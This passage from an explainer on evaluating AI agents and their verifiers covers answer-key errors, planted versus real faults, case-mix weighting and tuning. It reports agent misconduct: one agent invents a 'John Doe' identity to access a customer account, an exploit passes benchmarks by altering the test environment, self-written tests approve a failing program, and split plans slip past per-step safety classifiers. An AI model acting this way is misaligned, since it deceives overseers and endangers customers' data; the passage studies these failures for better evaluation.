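The table doesn't prove that checking would have saved the other 84 runs, because the agents chose whether to check. One agent always saw the evidence in time and another never saw it, so the differences between rows partly reflect differences between agents.

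The interface also strongly affects whether agents rely on the false message. In a separate comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation. With the same faults and agents, the number of runs that relied on the message rose from 76 of 115 to all 115.

Automatic labelling would have added more errors. A language model that had the definition of each fault judged whether the agent had relied on it. The model gave a verdict on 20 runs where the agent had not relied on the fault, and wrongly reported reliance in 16 of them. It seems to have detected that the fault was present rather than that the agent relied on it.

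### Injected faults and natural ones

Injected faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Logs to Faults*, using pipelines that answer questions from a collection of documents. One stage may rewrite the question, the next converts it into numbers for searching, and later stages find passages, rank them and write the answer. The researchers' tool, RAGLog, reads the logs and flags faulty stages.

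They compared RAGLog with two general coding agents on 1,500 ordinary runs and on 480 runs in which they tampered with one stage while the pipeline was running. Later stages could therefore react to the tampering, whereas in *CatchBench* they could not react to the edits. The table gives F1 scores.

| System | Natural faults | Runs with tampering |
|---|---|---|
| RAGLog | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Claude Code | 0.58 | 0.80 |
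| Codex | 0.52 | 0.82 |

RAGLog's lead over Codex shrank from 0.21 to a statistically insignificant 0.02 on injected faults. Someone who tested only with injected faults would conclude that the two were about equally good.

Part of the reason is that some injected faults are obvious in a log, such as a rewritten question that contains the wrong year. Codex found 2% of the faulty rewrites in the ordinary runs and 82% of those in the runs with tampering. The mix of faults also differed. The stage that converts the question into numbers accounted for 10 of the 670 natural faults, but 159 of the 419 faults in the runs with tampering.

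RAGLog's lead on natural faults may be somewhat inflated. Language models labelled both its training data and the test data, so RAGLog could have learned those models' labelling patterns as well as how to find faults. The coding agents had the same definitions of a fault but no labelled examples.

#### Tampering without a fault

Tampering with a stage doesn't always make its output faulty. If the tester pushes a useful passage down the ranking, for instance, the next stage may still receive enough information from other passages. Naveed and colleagues tampered with 634 runs and had language models label each stage without being given the location of the tampering. The labels confirmed a fault at the intended stage in only 345 runs, or 54%.

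The researchers favoured confirmed cases when choosing the final 480 runs, but 158 of those runs still had no confirmed fault at the intended stage. If they had labelled every stage they tampered with as faulty, a perfect detector would have appeared to miss about a third of the faults. The problem was much worse for some stages than others. In the final set, all 60 attempts to damage the rewriting stage worked, compared with 33 of 150 attempts on the stage that writes the answer.

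A precaution that takes less work is to compare each faulty run with a clean run on the same input. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for 250 runs with planted faults. A planted loop, for example, had to produce at least three identical tool calls. They also removed the markers that their injection software had left in the records.

These two precautions are in tension, because the fault has to leave evidence but the injection must not. One fault in that study may still leave evidence of both, because the software delayed tools by about 15 seconds each time. A detector trained on these runs could learn to look for 15-second delays and miss other unusual delays.

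### Correct work marked as failed

Answer keys for tasks without planted faults can also be wrong. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviews 150 runs that were marked as failures by five benchmarks for agents that operate websites and desktop software.

The verdict was wrong in 23 runs, or 15.3% (95% interval 10.4 to 22.0). In 16 of these (10.7% of all runs), the agent had done the task but the grader rejected the result. In the other 7 (4.7%), the task was broken and the agent had no fair chance of completing it.

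| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Grader errors | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Grading errors and problems in the test environment need different repairs. WebArena's grader rejected a correct list of five book recommendations. Better answer matching would fix that error. AssistantBench depends on the live web, where search errors and CAPTCHAs blocked the agents, so a better grader wouldn't help. One OSWorld task required agents to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data.

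WorkArena's clean record is encouraging, but with only 24 runs, the Wilson formula allows a true error rate of up to about 14%.

Suppose an agent passes 60% of a benchmark's tasks and fails 40%. If 10.7% of the failures were really successes, the agent completed another 4.3% of the tasks, or 64.3% in total. Another 1.9% of the tasks are broken, and excluding them raises the success rate to 64.3 ÷ 98.1, or about 65.5%.

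This correction may be too large, because Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures. If the benchmarks also passed some bad work, the true rate would be lower.

The audit's own labels also have limits. Two language models reviewed all 150 runs and disagreed about the verdict or the cause in 74. Two groups of people then labelled those 74 runs and 30 others. The remaining 46 labels rest only on agreement between the models.

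### AI-written and official verifiers

Tests sometimes accept wrong solutions. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes two reviews of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. In the first, developers screened 1,699 tasks and flagged 61.1% because the tests could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set, came from those that survived the screening, but a later audit found that 26 of them had tests that accepted wrong solutions.

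One exploit scored 100% on this set and on Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official verifier ran its tests in an environment that the agent could modify, and accepted whatever results they produced.

Writing good verifiers by hand is slow, so Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a system in which a language model writes them. The model gets the task and its starting files but no solution or attempt. It also gets a description of the evidence the verifier will receive, access to a library of domain rules, and nine principles for writing checks, such as accepting correct work in an unexpected form.

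The researchers compared the generated verifiers' verdicts with the official ones on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. The best of seven ordinary coding agents using the same model scored 0.73 and 0.39.

On Terminal-Bench, the ordinary coding agents scored worse mainly because they often failed to deliver a verifier, which counted as an error. The verifiers they did deliver erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, as did the programs in *VerifierBench*. The official verifiers have known defects that reject correct solutions and others that accept wrong ones, and the exploit shows how much wrong work they can accept.

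The agreement scores can't show whether generated or official verifiers are more accurate. Zhang and colleagues removed the cases in which they caught an official verifier accepting wrong work, then treated the remaining official verdicts as correct, so any disagreement counts against the generated verifier. Removing bad labels was sensible, but it means the scores measure agreement with a cleaned-up key rather than with the original benchmarks, which most people use.

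### A 98% score when 5% of the labels are wrong

If 50 of the labels in a 1,000-case suite are wrong, a perfect component would disagree with all 50 and score 95%.

Now suppose another component scores 98%, matching 980 labels. At most 950 of those labels are correct, so the component must have matched at least 30 wrong ones, giving the same wrong answer as the key each time.

Let a be the number of wrong labels that the component matched. It gave the right answer on 980 − a of the correctly labelled cases and on at most 50 − a of the wrongly labelled ones, so:

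right answers ≤ (980 − a) + (50 − a) = 1,030 − 2a

Since a is at least 30, the component was right on at most 970 cases. If a is 50, it was right on 930. Its true accuracy is therefore between 93% and 97%.

If 5% of the labels in an answer key are wrong, a perfect component scores 95%. A component that scores 98% is worse, because any score above the accuracy of the labels requires reproducing some of the key's errors. A developer who chose the higher score would therefore choose the wrong component.

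An answer key can easily inflate the score of a model that helped to write it. In *CatchBench*, two language models labelled the unneeded tools in 661 configurations. When the same two models took the test, their F1 scores were 0.82 and 0.96 on the 656 configurations that every method judged, while a model that had no part in the labelling scored 0.70. Part of the gap is automatic, because the key marked a tool as unneeded only when both models had said so.

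In the example, rechecking only the 20 cases in which the component and the key disagree would find at most 20 of the 50 wrong labels. The other 30 or more are among the 980 matches. A random sample of 100 matches would contain about three to five wrong labels, enough to reveal a problem but not to fix it. It is better to test the key before using it to score any component.

### Running the key on wrong solutions

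The screening that Zhang and colleagues applied to official verifiers is a good model, although not every benchmark went through every step.

1. Run the verifier on the reference solution, which it should accept.
2. Make solutions that are wrong on purpose, and check that the verifier rejects them. The researchers did nothing at all, stopped the reference script partway, corrupted one output file, or removed one line from a correct patch.
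3. Delete one of the verifier's checks and run it on the solutions again. If no verdict changes, none of the solutions tests that check.
4. Have a person examine every verdict that differs from the intended one.
5. Repeat the run three times and make sure the verdicts agree.

*GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) took the first two steps with 110 tasks in which a coding agent adds a missing feature to a video game. The reference solution had to pass, and the unfinished project had to fail because of the missing feature, not for an unrelated reason.

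An unfinished project is easy to reject, so the agents' own submissions were a harder test. Of the 1,210 submissions, 64 passed every test on a single copy of the game but failed tests on a connected player's copy. For example, a hit might lower a character's health on the server while other players still see full health. An answer key without the tests on connected copies would have accepted all 64. La and colleagues also deliberately broke working solutions to find which faults only the tests of a full game session would catch.

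### Rules that never affect an output

Wrong solutions can also reveal gaps in the test inputs. *DatalogBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can write programs in Datalog, a language in which a program is a set of rules for deriving facts. The benchmark grades a model's program by running it on held-out inputs and comparing the output with that of a reference program.

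Suppose the task is to list which towns a driver can reach from each town, using one-way roads. The reference program has two rules:

- If a road runs from A to B, the driver can reach B from A.
- If a road runs from A to B, and the driver can reach C from B, the driver can reach C from A.

If the test map has only two roads, from A to B and from C to D, deleting the second rule doesn't change the result. A model could leave out that rule, which is the hard part of the task, and still get full marks. Adding a road from B to C would expose the error, because the second rule is needed to show that the driver can reach C from A.

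Li and colleagues searched for such gaps in 136 tasks by deleting rules, deleting conditions and changing variables in the reference programs. The answer key distinguished 1,440 of the 1,521 altered programs from the originals, or 94.7%. With only one test input per task, it would have distinguished 1,246, or 82%, yet 57 of the tasks have only one.

The key did less well on five other kinds of alteration, distinguishing 693 of 800 altered programs (86.6%) from the original. Some of the remaining 107 compute the same thing as the original, so they aren't gaps in the key. A tester has to check for each one whether the rule is redundant or the inputs are too weak. Models may also make mistakes unlike any of these alterations, so 94.7% isn't an estimate of the share of wrong submissions the key would catch.

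### Labels from independent methods

All of these tests assume that the tester has chosen the right property to check. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) nearly chose the wrong one in *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3*. Their suite tests software that checks the programs running industrial equipment. Many of these programs are written as ladder diagrams, which resemble electrical circuits. The suite has 83 programs, each labeled as safe or as violating a given property.

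Two public collections offered pairs of normal and sabotaged programs, mostly for water treatment. Dantas and colleagues read the sabotaged code and found that the attackers had left the valve logic unchanged and added a loop that never ends once a sensor shows a certain value, which freezes the controller. These programs still satisfy the obvious property to test, that the valves work together safely, so an answer key based on it would have labelled every attack as safe. The researchers instead tested whether the program always finishes its cycle.

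They then recorded how they had established each label.

| Method | Labels |
|---|---|
| The program's design settles the answer | 36 |
| The program is a safe one with a known fault added | 29 |
| At least two checking tools agree, and a person has audited the result | 18 |

Dantas and colleagues say that they triangulate every verdict, but the counts by method add up to 83, which is only one recorded method per label. The record is still useful because readers who distrust agreement between tools can exclude the 18 labels based on it.

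Running a second tool with an unrelated method of proof gives stronger support for the labels. The main tool, ESBMC, matched 43 of the 45 labels for the programs it could read and left the other two undecided. The second, nuXmv, could read only 21 of the suite's 50 tasks, but its results matched the labels on all 24 programs it checked for unsafe combinations of outputs. It also settled two tasks that ESBMC had left undecided.

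Some programs have no single correct label because the tools disagree about how a standard timer behaves. A program can be safe under one tool's interpretation and unsafe under another's. In such cases, the suite allows a separate verdict for each tool.

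## What component scores predict about real use

A component that scores higher on a controlled suite is better at that suite's mix of cases. Whether customers get better results also depends on which cases they bring and how the rest of the pipeline uses the component's output.

### A better score and a worse refund service

Suppose refund requests come in n types. A component's failure rate in use is:

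failure rate = f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + … + fₙeₙ

Here fᵢ is the share of real requests of type i, and eᵢ is the component's error rate on that type. The average score on a suite follows the same formula, except that the tester sets the shares by deciding how many cases of each type to write.

In this invented example, the shop tests two versions of its compiler on 50 full refunds and 50 partial refunds.

| | Old compiler | New compiler |
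|---|---|---|
| Errors on 50 full refunds | 1 (2%) | 3 (6%) |
| Errors on 50 partial refunds | 20 (40%) | 10 (20%) |
| Failure rate on the suite | 21% | 13% |
| Failure rate in use, with 95% full refunds | 3.9% | 6.7% |

The new compiler scores higher on the suite, but it handles full refunds worse than the old one, and 95% of the shop's customers ask for full refunds. Switching to it would therefore make failures more common. It would reduce failures only if more than one request in six were for a partial refund.

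Testing equal numbers of each refund type helps show which type the compiler gets wrong. To forecast errors in real use, the shop should combine the error rates from the suite with the frequency of each type in its own records. It should also consider what each error costs. If a mistake on a partial refund costs more than 3.8 times as much as one on a full refund, the new compiler is the better choice after all.

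The reweighted comparison depends mostly on full refunds, where one compiler made one error in 50 cases and the other made three. That difference could easily be due to chance. The formula also assumes that the suite's full refunds are as hard as real ones. If the tester generated them from templates but customers write long, confused messages, the forecast will be too optimistic for both compilers.

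### From caught errors to correct spreadsheets

A large improvement in one component can nearly disappear before it reaches the user, as happened with the better router in the *COVER* study.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) examines the effect of a verifier in Leni, a commercial agent for business analysis. On SpreadsheetBench Verified, a set of 400 spreadsheet tasks, Leni scored 91.25%, while its main model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.25% with a minimal prompt. Prompting and the software around the model accounted for 9.5 points of the 11-point difference, and the verification step accounted for the other 1.5.

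After the main model edits a workbook, ordinary spreadsheet software recalculates the formulas, and a small trained model compares the results with the request. If the small model flags a problem, the main model tries to fix it. This check ran on 397 of the tasks.

| | Workbook correct | Workbook wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepted it** | 357 | 32 |
| **Verifier flagged it** | 0 | 8 (6 then fixed) |

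The verifier caught 8 of 40 errors (20%), and the main model fixed 6 of those 8 (75%). Together they repaired 0.20 × 0.75 = 15% of the errors. About 10% of the workbooks were wrong to begin with, so the repairs added 10% × 15% = 1.5 points.

Dastidar notes that the measured gain matches this calculation. The two must match because 40/397 × 8/40 × 6/8 equals 6/397. The calculation is more useful for predicting the gain under other conditions. If the main model improved until only 5% of workbooks were wrong, the same verifier would add 0.75 percentage points. On a component suite in which half the workbooks were wrong, it would repair 7.5% of all cases. Both figures assume that the catch and fix rates stay the same.

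False alarms can cancel the benefit. Let p be the share of work that is correct before the check, c the catch rate, r the fix rate, f the share of correct work that the verifier flags, and b the share of those false alarms that lead to damage. Then:

gain = (1 − p)cr − pfb

If 90% of workbooks were correct at the start, a verifier that caught 60% of errors, three times as many as Leni's, would add 4.5 points with the same fix rate. But if it also flagged 10% of the correct workbooks, and the main model damaged half of those while trying to fix them, the system would lose the same 4.5 points. Leni's verifier raised no false alarms in 357 correct workbooks, so its true false-alarm rate is probably below about 1%.

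The counts also show what to improve. Dastidar estimates that catching more errors could add up to 8 points, while fixing every error already caught would add only 0.5. Gaining 8 points would require the main model to fix every error the verifier newly caught. At the current fix rate, the gain would be 6 points, and it could be less if the missed errors are harder to fix than those already caught.

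In longer tasks, small gains at each step could add up. In a task with ten steps that each succeed 95% of the time, repairing 15% of the errors at every step would raise the success rate from about 60% to about 65%. Dastidar treats this as an untested prediction. Results on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks with tools, had seemed to support it, but no longer did after the company corrected a mistake in its scoring.

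This is Leni's evaluation of its own product, and the company hasn't released the small models. The 1.5-point figure is more reliable than the 9.5-point one because it comes from counting six repaired workbooks within one run, whereas the 9.5 depends on a public leaderboard score for the bare model.

### Blocked actions and unsafe successes

A verifier that blocks an unsafe action helps the customer only if the agent then finds a safe way to finish. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 2,970 simulated airline and retail customer service conversations, using two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest setup, the model called tools directly, while in the most protected one, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed action against the company's policy. The agent could revise a rejected action, but the software let the third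 attempt through regardless.

| | Tasks completed, without → with the check | Completed within policy, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues use the term "verifier tax" for the extra computation. The protected agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, although planning used some of the extra tokens. Dantas and colleagues use the term for the contrast between a high blocking rate and a low rate of safe completion.

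In this study, blocking didn't leave many more tasks unfinished, and neither meaning implies that it would. Among conversations without tool errors, agents completed 18.7% of tasks when the verifier had rejected something and 21.3% when it hadn't. The agents were already failing most tasks and breaking policy on most of the rest.

The paper's headline result is that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions. The paper is inconsistent about whether this is a share of actions or of conversations, and either reading is hard to reconcile with its audit. In that audit, 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations contained invented or unsupported identifiers. In one unprotected run, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, gained access to an account and completed the task, which the benchmark recorded as a success.

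The verifier was a language model reading text, and Sah and colleagues found that such verifiers struggle to track where an identifier came from. They propose using code to reject any identifier that the agent hasn't retrieved, but didn't test this. Their claim that agents almost never recover from a safety rejection in retail is also weak, because the GPT-OSS-20B result is based on three rejections. Dantas and colleagues point out that nobody has replicated the study.

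The gap between completion and safety also appears in larger models with higher completion rates. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 combinations of models and agent software on tasks with built-in risks. Of 4,461 unsafe runs, 4,344 (97.4%) passed the completion test. The agent with the highest completion rate, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, behaved unsafely in 89.8% of the runs it completed. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary work, where risks are presumably rarer, but they are a good reason to score completion and safety separately.

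### Acceptable steps in an unacceptable plan

A plan can be wrong even when every step passes its check. For example, an agent might extract customer records, reformat them and publish a dashboard. Each step can be routine, but together they may send personal data outside the company without the required approval.

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a 2026 AAAI symposium paper by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, tested 14 generated business requests of this kind. A language model turned each request into a three-step plan, and 10 of the 14 plans (71%) counted as policy violations. With so few scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 45% to 88%. The researchers chose the scenarios to produce violations, so 71% isn't an estimate for ordinary business requests.

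The abstract reports that every step passed six families of safety classifiers, but the paper's results don't support that. Only two of the classifiers decided whether a step passed. Of the other four, one flagged 16 of the 42 steps, and another, which read whole plans, flagged 11 of the 14 plans. Neither was much use, because in the harmless controls they also flagged 7 of 24 steps and all 8 plans, respectively. The results do support the claim that none of the six reliably distinguished the harmful plans from the harmless ones.

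It is also unclear how many violations appeared only in the combination of steps. A language model that checked the steps one by one found a problem in all 14 scenarios, so some of the failures may come from weak classifiers rather than from checking steps one by one.

The proposed remedy is a verifier that checks the whole plan. Together with a rule-based check on data flows, it detected all 10 violations, but this was guaranteed because a plan counted as a violation only if the same verifier had classified it as unsafe. It also accepted all 8 harmless plans, which is useful evidence, though by the Wilson formula the true rate of rejecting harmless plans could be as high as 32%.

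These problems don't change the logical point that a classifier shown only a step must give it the same verdict in every plan, even if the step is acceptable in one plan and harmful in another. The incident record split among three agents shows this more clearly. A suite for a verifier should include some pairs of plans that share a step but deserve different verdicts.

### What 150 incidents can tell a tester

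Records of real failures can help testers decide which cases to write. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) classifies 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. Ninety-seven came from public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 from anonymised company reports.

| Where the failure began | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Retrieving information | 38 |
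| Generating text | 31 |
| Using tools | 29 |
| Coordinating the components | 28 |
| Passing data between components | 24 |

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept running and passed its health checks while producing wrong output. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. At one company, a scheduled job changed the model that converted documents into numbers for searching, but the matching model for queries stayed the same. The system retrieved irrelevant documents and wrote fluent answers from them for nine days, until a customer complained.

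A tester can turn that incident into a case for the suite. But testers can't get the frequencies in the case-mix formula from these counts, because nobody recorded how many requests the systems handled without an incident. Paul and Nandy also included only incidents that had a documented root cause and had affected users or alerted staff. Failures that nobody noticed or explained are missing, so the true share of silent failures may be higher than 51%. The public reports are skewed towards two popular frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and the company reports come from only a few organisations.

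At least one of the documented causes looks doubtful. The paper attributes lost results to a conversion that changed 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, but Python and TypeScript normally store both decimals as the same number.

Paul and Nandy also report that quality checks between components catch 73% of silent failures before they reach users. They measured this by injecting faults into a six-component test system, with one scenario for each of their 23 types of failure. They ran no experiments in live systems. This is evidence that the checks can catch such faults, but the percentage would change with the mix of faults and the design of the system.

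### Do artificial faults stand in for real ones?

Software engineers faced this question long before AI agents existed. They often evaluate tests using mutants, programs that contain one small, automatically generated change, such as a plus sign replaced by a minus. Andrews (2005) found that tests detected mutants about as easily as real faults, while hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect.

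*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) reports a much larger study, with 357 real faults from five Java programs and 230,000 mutants. For each real fault, the researchers compared two sets of tests that differed only in the test that exposed the fault, to see whether that test also caught more mutants.

Existing kinds of mutants, which are small artificial faults inserted into code, could stand in for 73% of the real faults. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger kinds of mutants, and the researchers attributed the remaining 17% to an inherent limit of the method. Test suites that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even when they ran the same share of the code.

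Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They studied tools that rank the lines of a program by how likely each is to contain the fault. Earlier papers had made ten claims that one such tool was better than another, mostly based on artificial faults. Pearson and colleagues tested these claims on 2,995 artificial faults and then on 310 real faults from the same programs.

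| | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Claim supported | 7 | 0 |
| Claim reversed, or no significant difference | 3 | 10 |

On real faults, four of the ten claims reversed and the other six showed no significant difference. For example, a tool called Metallaxis beat one called Ochiai on artificial faults and lost to it on real ones. Even on artificial faults, only three of the seven supported claims involved a difference large enough to matter.

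A mutant usually has exactly one faulty line, but real faults are often more complex. According to figures that Pearson and colleagues cite, 76% of real fixes change more than one statement, and 30% only add code, in which case there is no faulty line to find.

The two studies share several researchers and many of the same faults, but their results are compatible because they address different questions. Just and colleagues asked whether a test suite that catches more mutants also catches more real faults, which can be true even if mutants only roughly correspond to real faults. Pearson and colleagues asked which of several similar tools is best, and a small mismatch between artificial and real faults can change that answer.

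The same distinction probably applies to agents. If a verifier accepts a refund of $800 instead of $80, the developers have found a real weakness, even if the case is artificial. But the shop shouldn't choose one verifier over another because it catches 94% of planted errors rather than 91%. RAGLog's lead over Codex almost vanished on injected faults, so the gap between two verifiers on planted errors may not match the gap in real use.

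### Tuning on the same suite

When developers try many versions of a component and keep the one with the highest score, some of that version's lead will be luck. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) sets out conditions under which the selected version's score is still evidence that it will be better in use.

Hiding the test from the developers isn't enough, because each rejected submission still gives them a little information about it. Suppose a hidden test consists of one task drawn at random from 20, and each of 20 versions can do a different one of those tasks. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. But if the developers submit all 20 in turn, one is certain to pass, even though they never see the task and no version is better than the others.

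Lu therefore requires fresh cases for every comparison. The developers must first fix the new version, the current version, the number of cases and the standard for approval. They then run both versions on the same m cases and calculate the difference in score for each, on a scale from −1 to 1. They approve the new version only if:

average difference > τ + b + √(2 ln(1/δ) ÷ m)

Here τ is the smallest improvement they want, δ is the risk they accept of approving a version that improves by less than τ, and b is an allowance for the improvement being smaller in real use than on the suite. The square root term accounts for chance variation in the sample.

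With 1,000 cases, a 5% risk, and τ and b both set to zero, the new version must lead by more than 7.7 points. If the developers plan to compare 20 versions with a 5% risk across all of them, they can allow 0.25% for each. The required lead then rises to 10.9 points, and each comparison needs its own 1,000 cases. Versions they reject count towards the 20. This rule is cautious because it works for any score within the range. Methods that use more information about the scores could often need fewer cases.

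The hardest part is choosing b. The new compiler in the refund example led by 8 points on the suite. If it kept that lead on 1,000 fresh cases with the same equal mix, it would clear the 7.7-point threshold, and the shop would adopt it even though it fails more often in use. The suite overstated the new compiler's improvement by 10.8 points, so b would have to be at least that large. More cases of the same kind would make the shop more confident in the wrong answer. Lu says b needs a justification from outside the test. A shop might get one by comparing past suite results with what happened after release.

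#### When the agent writes the tests

The problem is worse when an agent improves itself and also writes the tests. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote programs to play Atari games and tests for those programs, then revised both over ten rounds. GPT-5.5's final Pong program got a perfect score on the model's own tests but scored −21 in the game, the worst possible result.

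The researchers then added a hidden check that compared each new program with the current one and returned only "accept" or "reject". In the game Breakout, this raised the average final score for each of the six models tested, for instance from 7.4 to 15.2 for GPT-5.5. Each model had only three runs and the scores varied a lot, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Lu adds that a hidden check reused over several rounds still doesn't meet the requirement for fresh cases.

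#### When the update changes its surroundings

An update can also change the conditions it will face. For example, if a shop starts approving refunds faster, more customers may ask for them. In *When Better Gets Worse*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied this in simulated games where other players respond to an agent's new strategy. In 51 of 90 decisions, no update that ranked best on the quick test was also among the best after the other players responded. In one set of poker games, 2.5% of the updates that looked like improvements made things worse when opponents had one step to respond, compared with 51.7% when they had eight.

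A test can be accurate on average and still lead to bad decisions. For example, a test might rank 100 strategies correctly except for swapping two neighbours. Its average error would be tiny, but it would give the wrong answer every time an agent proposed moving from the better neighbour to the worse one. When only a limited number of realistic tests can be run, Wang and colleagues recommend using them on the updates where the result could change the decision. This clearly helped in one poker game and in simulated driving, made little difference in another poker game, and had an unclear effect in their main test on a set of multiplayer games.

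### From isolated tests to field trials

A field trial assigns live requests at random to the old or new version. This avoids much of the guesswork because the requests arrive in their real proportions and the whole pipeline runs. In the refund example, about 1,000 requests per version would give the shop an 80% chance of detecting the rise in failures from 3.9% to 6.7%.

The shop still has to find out which refunds went wrong, and that is hard when failures are silent. Trying the new version on real work also exposes customers to its mistakes, so it makes sense to run the cheaper tests first. And real work doesn't always reveal a difference, as the main test of PORTICO on real repositories showed.

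| Evidence | Claim it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Component tested alone on constructed cases | It handles these types of case with about this error rate | How common each type is, and whether the system benefits |
| The same error rates, weighted by real frequencies | It will make about this many errors in use | Whether real cases of each type are harder |
| Planted faults | The suite or verifier can detect these faults | Which of two similar tools is better on real faults |
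| Replays of recorded failures | The new version handles these known failures | How it handles failures that nobody recorded |
| Whole pipeline with the component removed or replaced | The component changes results by this much on these tasks | Whether the effect lasts when other components or tasks change |
| End-to-end benchmark with separate completion and safety scores | The system completes these tasks and follows these rules at these rates | Which component causes the failures, and how the system does on other tasks |
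| Fresh paired cases after tuning | The selected version is better on this mix of cases | Whether the improvement carries over to live requests |
| Randomised field trial | The new version changed the measured outcomes for these users during this period | Rare failures, unmeasured harms and later changes in use |
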